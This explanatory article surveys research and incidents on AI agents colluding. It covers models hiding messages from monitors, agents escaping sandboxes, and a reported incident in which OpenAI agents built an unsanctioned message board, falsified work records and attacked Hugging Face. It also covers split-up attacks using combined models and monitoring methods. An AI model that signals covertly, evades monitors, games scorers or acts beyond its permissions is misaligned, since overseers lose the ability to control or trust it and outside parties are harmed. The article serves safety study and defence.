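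GPT-4 did poorly at the tasks that the more advanced techniques require. It couldn't carry out proper encryption unaided. Perfectly secure steganography relies on couplings, which pair two probability distributions. GPT-4 could construct valid couplings for distributions with up to about ten options each, but it found the lowest-entropy coupling only when each distribution had two options.

Motwani and colleagues concluded that the models of the day could not do advanced steganography, and that monitoring combined with standard security measures would probably be enough to contain the risk of collusion for the time being.

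Their results suggested that tools might change this. With a code interpreter, which lets a model write and run programs, GPT-4 could encrypt messages and compute the low-entropy pairings it had failed to compute alone. The limit applied to what the model could do without tools, and agents increasingly have them.

### Would a model hide something without being asked?

The same researchers ran a case study on whether GPT-4 was inclined to hide messages. They gave it the role of a financial adviser working for the government, along with invented confidential information about several companies. They prohibited it from sharing any of this information under any circumstances and told it that an overseer monitored every conversation. When a user asked whether to invest in one of the companies, GPT-4 declined to give specific advice.

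The researchers then added some material that could serve as a code and told GPT-4 that only it and the user could see this material. When asked the same question, GPT-4 passed on the confidential recommendation in code without being instructed to. An overseer without the material could not easily interpret the message.

To find out what caused the change, Motwani and colleagues varied the set-up:

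- When they left out the rules altogether, GPT-4 shared the information, as one would expect.
- When they kept the prohibition but didn't mention an overseer, it also shared the information, sometimes without using the code.
- When they stressed that the overseer couldn't see the shared material, it leaked.
- When they said that the overseer could see everything, it refused.
- When they removed the statement that only GPT-4 and the user had access, it refused.
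- When they reminded it that the situation was real and not a game, it still leaked.

They concluded that the model understood the roles of all three parties and colluded only when it knew it would not get caught. The incentive argument seems to explain this pattern, since the prohibition was the same in almost every version and GPT-4's behaviour changed with the apparent chance of detection.

The published evidence, however, consists only of example conversations, with no count of how often GPT-4 leaked. The material that served as a code also described itself as a way for language models to communicate, and a model trained to follow hints in its instructions might have taken this as a request. Motwani and colleagues similarly attribute the behaviour to GPT-4's training to be useful. The case study is evidence that a model will sometimes secretly break a confidentiality rule, but because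 the other party was a human user, it leaves open whether two agents would arrive at the same arrangement between themselves.

In another variant, GPT-4 used no explicit code and disguised the advice as remarks on a harmless subject. The instructions here came even closer to giving permission. A second model with no special knowledge could work out roughly what the message meant, so an overseer could have done the same. Motwani and colleagues reply that an overseer who flagged every message like this would also flag a great many innocent ones.

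### What can pairs of models do now?

*Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that agents with ordinary tools can now build working covert channels, and that covert communication "is no longer bottlenecked by cryptographic expertise". The earlier conclusion that advanced techniques were out of reach therefore no longer holds. But perfect security also requires a shared key and exact knowledge of what innocent text looks like, and tools alone don't provide either.

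Models have also improved at hiding information without tools. According to *Despite Instructions*, Zolkowski and colleagues (2026) showed that language models can do this in ordinary text when asked, even if nobody gives them a code. In the paper's own experiments, from September 2026, nobody asked the models to hide information. The experiments tested whether two models with no previous contact could develop a private code while they worked, even though the sender was instructed to keep the secret.

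In the simpler experiment, the sender saw one of four secret values and chose one of four summaries of the same public report. All four summaries were accurate, and none mentioned the secret. The receiver guessed the value, and both models then learned only whether the guess was right. The researchers ran 15 games of 24 rounds for each of nine pairings of models. By the end, six of the nine pairings did better than the 25% accuracy expected from random guessing, and pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95%.

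Much of the pairs' success depended on feedback. The researchers took Sol games that had run for eight rounds and continued each one both with and without feedback. Pairs that kept receiving it finished about 29 percentage points higher than pairs that didn't. Some information leaked without the sender adapting or intending to leak it. When the researchers erased the sender's memory throughout, the receiver still beat chance because the sender habitually used the same sentence for one particular value.

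The other experiment was closer to real work. A security company's agent knew which of four network connections was malicious but had to keep this confidential. It wrote a summary of a public report for a customer's agent, which then chose a connection to block. Both agents scored if the customer's agent blocked the malicious connection. A monitor read each summary before delivery and had instructions to stop anything that seemed to disclose the finding or contain a code. This recreated the situation that the incentive argument assumes, with a shared reward for leaking and a downside only if the monitor noticed. Sol acted as receiver and monitor in every game, and five models took turns as sender for ten games of 60 rounds each.

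| Sender | Final accuracy (guessing: 25%) | Final messages that passed the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 10% |

Results varied widely between senders. Sol and Terra succeeded in all ten games, and Claude Opus 5 succeeded in three. Luna's messages usually got past the monitor, but the receiver couldn't extract anything from them. Sonnet scored below chance because the monitor rejected nearly all its final messages and each rejection counted as a failure, so its score is weak evidence of whether the receiver could have understood them. The researchers suspect that some models have crossed a threshold of ability. But with only five senders and one receiver, it is hard to tell whether the differences come from ability or from how developers trained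 the models.

The researchers also checked that the receiver was reading the wording by replacing the sender's final summary in the Sol games with one the sender had written for a different connection. The receiver followed the substitute in all 160 decisions. When they gave the original summaries to a receiver with no memory of the earlier rounds, its accuracy fell to 26.2%, about the same as guessing.

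That last result explains why the monitor failed. The monitor was the same model as the receiver, but it lacked the history that gave the wording its meaning. The result also supports Drexler's preference for one-off decisions, since a receiver that forgot everything after each round could not have learned the code. But limiting its memory to the latest eight rounds was not enough, since the receiver still answered 95.6% of the final checks correctly.

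These conditions favoured the agents. The secret had only four possible values (two bits), and the public report stayed the same for all 60 rounds. The agents got immediate feedback each round, and the sender could see which connection the receiver had chosen. In most real jobs, the documents change and feedback is slower and less clear. Still, the agents had no code, no shared key and no opportunity to negotiate, and agents in the 2024 tests had usually failed even to agree on a moderately complex scheme.

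### How much of an agent's planning can an overseer see?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in what researchers call a chain of thought, and an overseer may be able to read this as well as the messages. If an agent has to plan a hidden message in writing, the plan may expose it, however innocent the message looks. This safeguard could weaken if models learn to solve hard problems without writing anything down, or to control what they write in their reasoning.

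The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked both in pre-release tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers typically have one advanced AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning.

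*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any working, including problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without being told to.

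AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can reach. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, but it still refused to try in 64% of its test runs overall. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

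OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives a reason to expect the trend to continue. Models that predict text better after their initial training tend to reason better without writing. Later training by trial and error, or on text that other models produced, can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI's researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable.

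All of this concerns single models, and solving a mathematics problem silently is a different skill from agreeing on a code with a partner. Silent reasoning matters for collusion because it could hide a model's plans from an overseer. In the 2024 hidden-word test, the sender spelled out its plan before it wrote the message, so anyone who could read the plan would have known the word. If a model could plan silently, its overseer would have only the message to examine. AISI's researchers also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, as GPT-4 did in the role of financial adviser. If a model recognises that a test is monitored, the test may therefore underestimate what the model would do when it expects no one to be watching.

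## Have AI agents coordinated out of sight in practice?

AI agents have coordinated out of sight on a large scale, though as far as anyone knows without steganography. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents improvised a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Weeks earlier, OpenAI staff had seen agents using a similar board and had let them continue.

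Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26, one by OpenAI and the other by Wijk and colleagues, who had worked on site at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

### How the message board began

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, which proves that it broke in. Each agent worked in its own closed environment without direct internet access, but OpenAI connected them all to one internal service so they could install software. Through that service, an agent could see what others were fetching and leave entries for them to find.

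Agents had discovered this during training. According to OpenAI, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on May 12 asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. Around May 26, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the resulting board. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to agents communicating through the service, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. In early July, the agents' traffic brought the service down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the board, and resumed testing on July 7. The incident response leaders still didn't know how much the agents had been communicating.

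About a day later, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started a new board. It had concluded that its task was impossible because nothing in the program used the output of the flaw it was supposed to exploit. It had also noticed traces of other agents, guessed that some had similar tasks, and posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. A smaller board had started elsewhere in the service about five hours earlier, and PHASEONE10841 apparently didn't know about it, so agents seem to have thought of starting a board at least twice in one day.

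Many of them were stuck in the same way. ExploitGym wasn't meant to include impossible tasks, but in an estimated 30–40% of the programs the specified flaw can't be used to get the flag. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible. Agents also became more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

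### From asking for help to giving orders

Wijk and colleagues found that within four hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would check the record of their work and reject any flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI used no such scorer, but much of what the agents did next, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get around one.

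About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent over its notes, and the newcomer took charge, though nobody had given it any authority over the other agents. It reasoned that it should delegate work and "not own everything", and sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it issued about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents they sampled at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to it.

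The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could own a piece of work, tell others to hold off, or veto a plan. When one agent found that an unresponsive teammate's shared file had vanished, it announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file with a backup. The owner thanked it on returning. Another agent proposed something riskier, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents adopted cryptographic signatures to prove who had written what.

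The group achieved some results that no agent could have achieved alone. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't learn how the scoring works and then use that knowledge. In a group, some members can submit early and arrange for information to reach the rest. For these experiments, recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to risk failing their own tasks. One agent accepted the "permadeath" required of it.

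Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of these milestones. They are less sure how much the coordination helped overall, because the agents never found a general way past the scorer they imagined. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which coordinated groups found about as many software vulnerabilities as separate agents that processed the same amount of text. Anderson suspects that coordination matters more in a real attack, where agents can act in parallel before the defenders respond and combine their discoveries.

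### Why did so many join the attack?

The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for records of earlier ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On July 10, one of them found working login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Only about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part until early the next morning, when one agent extracted private data from Hugging Face and another confirmed that the method worked. Hundreds then stopped their other work to join. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly.

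That percentage comes from a selected group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never appeared on the board. As Anderson points out, an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat.

Wijk and colleagues had AI models label the motives that 100 agents expressed in their written reasoning when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

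| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Getting the program they had to attack reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

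The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, but they found strong evidence that agents often knew they were doing something their task didn't permit. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed more restraint. One agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people to gain access. The investigators also searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did so.

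### Did the agents disguise their messages?

Wijk and colleagues report no steganography. The posts they published are in compressed English, with much jargon and words joined by underscores. The founder's first message ended "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", meaning that nothing used the output of its flaw and that it wanted suggestions.

The agents encoded the files they shared, but mostly just to send them as text. The investigators identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 of them. Most were compressed archives in standard formats that anyone can open. Another 28 carried the marker of a common encryption program. Wijk and colleagues list these without comment, so it is unclear what they contained or whom the agents wanted to stop from reading them. OpenAI also reports that an agent encrypted a private archive before storing it on a public site. In both cases the files themselves were openly visible.

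The board could still have contained hidden messages. About 82,000 entries didn't fit any of the investigators' categories, although most looked like fragments of files. Wijk and colleagues also describe no test for steganography. But agents that openly discussed how to cheat had little reason to disguise what they wrote.

Although the posts on the board were in plain language, the investigators struggled with many of them until they had pieced together the context, whereas agents often seemed to understand them at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Motwani and colleagues had argued that copies share much common knowledge, which may have let the agents on the board write, without agreeing on a code, in a shorthand that outsiders found obscure.

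The agents tried to conceal their conduct from the imaginary scorer. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contain falsified records of what an agent did. All the falsifications that the investigators noticed occurred in small, obvious tests. The agents did not alter their written reasoning, where they discussed the cheating quite frankly. They rarely wrote about deceiving people. This fits the incentive argument, in which agents hide only what they expect to lose points for. They thought a scorer would penalise the wrong actions in their records, so they falsified the records, but they had no reason to think that anyone would penalise the messages.

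If that explanation is right, the openness may not last. Anderson warns that when developers add another model to penalise agents for bad behaviour that still earns a high reward, training can teach the agents to misbehave more subtly or to collude against that model.

The July agents needed only an unwatched place to coordinate. Yet OpenAI's staff had twice seen agents using the earlier board and had not regarded agents talking to each other as an emergency. OpenAI now says its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

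### How good is the evidence?

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the agents operated "under reduced safeguards". It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. Anderson adds that the models had reduced refusals and that OpenAI had intentionally disabled monitoring. According to OpenAI's technical report, however, general security monitoring was running and raised the alarm in June. The monitoring of written reasoning had concentrated on employees' use of coding agents, not on research runs.

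The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often agents in commercial products would do the same. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. However, OpenAI designed those tests after the incident and has the most to gain from the result.

The outside investigation had tight limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site over three visits. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed on the seven questions with them in advance. It could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access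 to OpenAI's models. They also admit they worried that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

Another limitation is that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did most of the reading. About 5% of the agents ran on Sol, and the rest ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. The investigators found that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

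Even so, the basic facts are solid. On the first two visits, the investigators had only a minority of the relevant transcripts, but by the third they had nearly all of them and could match 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their collection. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the descriptions of motives, which depend heavily on Sol's reading.

Critics have mostly blamed OpenAI rather than the investigators. One commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* praised the work but objected that OpenAI had imposed "extremely restrictive terms" and then taken credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, required by law if necessary. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI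 offers straight laced postmortem* (2026), complained that the company's own report quotes almost none of the reasoning of its models or its employees. Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI's summary says the early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, while the full report says only that they "could" have.

These objections are strongest on the questions that the outsiders were not allowed to investigate. The public has to rely on OpenAI's word for why staff let the agents continue after seeing the board and how training produced agents that behaved this way.

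### A second case, at the UK's AI Security Institute

Another developer's model did something similar in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

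One agent left messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, where anyone on the internet could read them, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing the accounts and material it had created, and later agents found and used them. The runs were supposed to be separate, but the agents again linked them by writing in a place they could all reach.

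AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits, but in others agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world. Later agents also built on what an earlier one had left behind, so the nine runs provide much less evidence than nine independent runs would.

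Anderson says Anthropic agents coordinated in this case while pressuring a volunteer to accept malicious code. But AISI attributes the pressure to a single agent that invented several fake identities, and lists the collaboration between agents separately. One agent with several accounts may have looked just like a group to the volunteer.

### What do smaller experiments add?

Controlled experiments could in principle show what makes agents cooperate, which is hard to learn from an accident. The AI Alignment Foundation ran a preliminary test of whether agents would post a secret token. They did so in one of 43 ordinary trials (2%) and in 15% of 181 trials in which peers offered conditional help. If the trials were independent and the offer made no difference, a gap that large in that direction would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. But one more post in the ordinary trials would have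 doubled their rate, so the result justifies little beyond a larger test.

The test may also have little bearing on the July incident. It concerned conditional help, and Wijk and colleagues found that explicit trades made up a very small minority of activity on the board. Agents there mostly shared what they knew without asking for anything in return.

Emergence AI's simulations support even weaker conclusions about frequency, because there were only eight. An event that happens in none of eight independent runs could still have a true rate as high as about 31%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Having many agents in each run doesn't solve this, because agents that influence one another don't provide independent observations.

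### Why did agents cooperate without being told to?

OpenAI attributes much of this to training. It trains its leading models to split large jobs among several agents, which communicate through an official tool. It believes the agents carried this habit into settings without the tool. When it reviewed past training runs, it found that agents had occasionally improvised their own channels and earned rewards by doing so. In one run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. The main model had also trained during the weeks when the first board existed, which may be why a replacement appeared so quickly.

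A second explanation is that agents copied one another. The reasoning about "peers doing it" suggests this, as does the jump in participation from about 20% to over 90%. But the jump came just after an agent had confirmed that the attack worked. That would have given each of several hundred agents that wanted the same information a good reason to switch, even if none cared what the others did. Anderson also cites an experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) on how misaligned ideas spread between agents, which found the risk easy to reduce for now.

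The third candidate explanation is reward-seeking, meaning that the agents wanted a passing score and used whatever helped. This explains well who came to the board, since nearly all the tasks discussed there were ones that no model had solved, and why 97 out of 100 wanted to know about the scorer. It explains less well why some agents gave up their own chances. Some of them believed they were bound to fail anyway, so they had little to lose. But others spent effort on work that they knew could benefit only their peers. An agent that cared only about its own score would have let others do that work while it looked after its own task, and Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of this.

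The three explanations fit together fairly well. Agents looked for a way to cheat because their tasks were impossible, they had learned in training to treat other agents as colleagues, and they learned where to direct their efforts from news of a success. The role of training is the least certain, because only OpenAI has seen the evidence. The main model's 95% share of the agents doesn't settle the question either, since Wijk and colleagues don't say how many agents of each model OpenAI launched.

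Mythos 5 could help settle the matter. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably also trains its models to work in teams, but this is a guess. He would be less worried if team training explained most of the behaviour than if agents had learned through ordinary trial-and-error training that recruiting others is generally useful. Developers can change team training, but it would be much harder to remove a strategy that agents learn whenever a task is difficult enough.

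### Which of the Oxford predictions came true?

Anderson says three of the dangers described in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* have now happened: rogue swarms that arise from misaligned objectives, social engineering by several agents, and attacks split into harmless-looking parts. The third danger refers to the GTG-1002 espionage campaign of 2025, which people directed.

The July incident clearly supports the first prediction. Hundreds of agents formed an organisation that nobody had asked for and used it to attack a company unconnected to their developer. Anderson notes that their aim stayed modest, since they were only trying to pass a test. The second prediction has weaker support, because the pressure in the AISI case came mainly from one agent, and the investigators describe only one plan to email a dataset owner, which the OpenAI agents vetoed.

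The prediction about hidden channels was only half right. Agents did set up channels that their designers had not intended, at two organisations and with models from two developers. But in the Oxford team's example, even a complete log of the message board would reveal nothing, whereas three investigators reconstructed most of what the agents had done on the real board from a nearly complete log.

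## How can actions that each look harmless add up to an attack?

Actions that look harmless separately can combine into an attack. Suppose a company lets one agent read its customer records and another send email to outsiders. Each passes a safety check on its own, because the first can't send anything out and the second can't open the records. But if the two share a folder, the first can copy customer data into it and the second can email that data to outsiders.

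Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call this non-compositionality, meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. When harm depends on how the agents' actions combine, passing every check on the individual agents does not establish that the whole system is safe. This doesn't mean that most groups of safe agents are dangerous, or that checking individual agents is useless.

### A proof with three abilities

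*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a formal proof that starts with a list of every ability the agents in a system might have, and a set of rules of the form "whoever has all of these abilities also has that one". For any set of abilities A, the closure cl(A) is A plus everything that follows from it under the rules. Some abilities are forbidden, and A is safe if cl(A) contains none of them.

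The company example needs three abilities: reading the records (r), emailing outsiders (e) and leaking the records (f). Only f is forbidden, and the only rule is that r and e together give f. Then

cl({r}) = {r} and cl({e}) = {e}, but cl({r, e}) = {r, e, f}.

The two agents are unsafe together even though each is safe alone, which completes the proof. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine permissions.

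The failure can occur only if some rule needs at least two abilities at once. If every rule needed only one, everything the group could do, some member could do alone, and checking each member would be enough. Spera examined 900 records of AI systems doing tasks with several tools and found such joint requirements in 42.6% of them. The tasks were ordinary, so this is evidence that abilities often depend on each other, but not that the combinations are often dangerous.

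The remedy in the same framework is to check the pooled abilities of all the agents together. Gaining an ability never removes another, so if the whole group is safe, every smaller group within it is safe too. Twenty agents can form more than a million groups, but a single check, which takes little computing power, can show that all of them are safe.

A complete list is hard to make. Spera assumes that someone knows every relevant ability and rule in advance, and that agents never lose an ability once they have it. But OpenAI gave its agents a service for installing software and they used it as a message board, which presumably nobody had listed as an ability. Even with a complete list, the check could forbid normal work, because it covers everything agents could do, whether or not they ever would. Most companies need someone to read customer records and someone to send email, and a strict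 version of the check would forbid that combination.

The Oxford team also cites an engineering study to support the claim that certifying each component is not enough. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, argue that safety emerges from the interactions among models, tools, data and the software that coordinates them. Their evidence is a case study rather than a theorem. It covers one research assistant made by NVIDIA, where most of them work, and includes records of more than 10,000 runs. They are also fairly optimistic about what can be learned from individual components. They estimate a system's risk from the risks of its components, and add the ways one failure can set off or worsen another.

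A group can also lack a good property that all its members have. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents can be incorrigible even when each agent is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction from people.

### Swarms and mixed teams

Two of the Oxford team's ten classes of threat depend directly on agents combining their actions. In one, the swarm attack, many similar agents together do what one could not. An existing example is the denial-of-service attack, in which thousands of computers send requests to a website until it stops responding. A site that can handle 10,000 requests a second fails if 20,000 agents each send one a second, even though any ordinary visitor might send requests at that rate. Similarly, agents with restricted access could each collect a fragment of information, and the fragments together might reveal something none of the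 agents was supposed to learn. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that the damage can be unintentional. An agent with a legitimate goal could direct so many others to the same resource that it collapses.

A heterogeneous attack uses agents with different strengths and restrictions. One model may be capable of a difficult task but refuse harmful requests, while another accepts harmful requests but lacks the skill. An attacker with access to both may be able to use the first for the difficult steps and the second for the steps the first would refuse.

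Spera's proof covers only heterogeneous attacks, in which agents combine different abilities. The framework treats each ability as either present or absent, so a thousand identical agents have the same pooled abilities as one. Proving that a swarm of identical agents is unsafe requires counting something, such as requests per second.

Defenders also have to treat swarms and mixed teams differently. A swarm tends to show up in totals, so a website can limit its overall traffic without knowing which visitors belong to the attack. A mixed team may send only a handful of requests to each of several companies, so no total would look unusual.

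### From under 3% to 43%

The standard evidence for heterogeneous attacks is *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), which tested whether models would write programs that worked but contained a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, nearly always refused. Meta's Llama 2 70B usually tried but wasn't skilled enough. Each model succeeded less than 3% of the time alone, but together they succeeded 43% of the time.

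Other pairings gained much less:

| Weaker model | Success alone | Success combined with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 31% |

The famous pair had the largest gain of any tested, so it is a poor guide to the typical gain. Mistral 7B already succeeded about a quarter of the time without help. GPT-4 judged the programs because hiring security experts would have cost too much.

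As a control, a single model divided the task and did all the parts itself. Llama 2 70B reached only 3.3% this way, so nearly all of its gain came from being combined with a different model rather than from dividing the work.

Opus's safety training worked as Anthropic intended. A developer testing Opus alone would have measured a success rate of zero, and Opus produced no harmful code in the combination either. Jones and colleagues concluded that even a perfectly aligned model can enable misuse.

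All of these models are long out of date, but newer ones can be combined too. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, gave hard security exercises to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. It solved none of them alone, but it solved between 37% and 40% when it could call on stronger agents that did not have the full context of the task.

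### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) documents a real decomposition attack, meaning an attack divided into parts that each look harmless. In mid-September 2025, the company detected an operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and describes as Chinese state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

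People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude agents did 80–90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several requests a second. The group's software divided the operation into technical tasks and gave them to separate agents without showing them the wider purpose. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

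This wasn't collusion as defined earlier, because the agents were doing what their principal wanted. It also falls between the two Oxford classes, because the agents were copies of one model, as in a swarm, but did different jobs, as in a mixed team.

It is hard to tell exactly what Anthropic's monitoring missed, because the company does not disclose how long detection took, how many accounts were involved or what its monitors had flagged before then. It acknowledges that the attackers escaped notice long enough to launch their campaign, and reports that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Brown and colleagues write that Anthropic later identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions, but Anthropic's own report doesn't describe this.

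Anderson concludes that the monitoring failed because the attackers divided the work. That is plausible, and Anthropic responded partly by developing new ways to investigate large distributed operations. But the attackers also lied to Claude about who they were and what the work was for. The same lie might have fooled a monitor with access to the whole operation, so the campaign is weaker evidence about the effect of dividing the work than a controlled experiment would be.

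### Ten weak clues

Bayes' rule shows how much an overseer loses by judging actions one at a time. Suppose that one in every thousand customers of an AI service is an attacker. A customer's agents take ten actions, and each action is twice as likely if the customer is attacking as if the customer is innocent. Before seeing any of them, the overseer puts the odds of an attack at 1 to 999. Each independent action multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio L, the probability of the action under attack divided by its probability under innocence:

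odds after = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × … × L₁₀.

After one action, the odds are 2 to 999, a probability of about 0.2%. All ten actions together multiply the original odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes them 1,024 to 999, a probability of about 51%.

| Actions pooled | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 20% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 12 | 80% |
| 15 | 97% |

An overseer that judges each action separately never reaches an estimate above the 0.2% in the first row. If it raised an alarm at that level, about 499 of every 500 alarms would be false. Even 51% justifies only a closer look, since almost half of the customers with such a record would be innocent.

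The combined evidence also depends on how much evidence each action provides. If the attacker chooses actions that are only 1.2 times as likely in an attack as among innocent customers, ten of them raise the probability of an attack to 0.6%, and the overseer needs 38 to reach even odds. If every action, given the ones before it, is equally common in attacks and among innocent customers, the ratio is always 1 and pooling the actions doesn't help the overseer detect the attack, just as with perfectly secure steganography.

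### What pooling needs

The multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent, meaning that among attackers, and likewise among innocent customers, taking one action doesn't change the chance of taking another. Real actions often share an innocent cause. A company testing its own defences, for example, may do ten suspicious things in one afternoon. Suppose the first action still doubles the odds of an attack, but each of the other nine multiplies them by only 1.2 because it was largely to be expected after the first. The correct probability is then about 1%, but an overseer who treated the clues as independent would still calculate 51% and would accuse many security testers.

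The overseer also has to know which actions belong together. An attacker who spreads the ten actions over five accounts leaves two on each, and the probability for each account is 0.4%. The overseer can't solve this by pooling suspicious actions from all accounts. If one innocent action in ten looks suspicious, a service with 100,000 innocent actions a day will have about 10,000 suspicious ones, and any ten of those would look like strong evidence of an attack. The overseer needs some other evidence that the actions are linked, such as a shared payment card or a common target.

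Brown and colleagues built a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts, tracks weak signs of suspicion in each group, and has a language model review the evidence when enough has accumulated. In simulated traffic, it caught distributed attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor, with almost no delay for about 99% of requests. The advantage shrank as the researchers added harmless traffic, presumably because more harmless requests then resembled the harmful ones. The simulations had 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. The ratio could be far higher on a large commercial service, so the advantage there might be smaller still.

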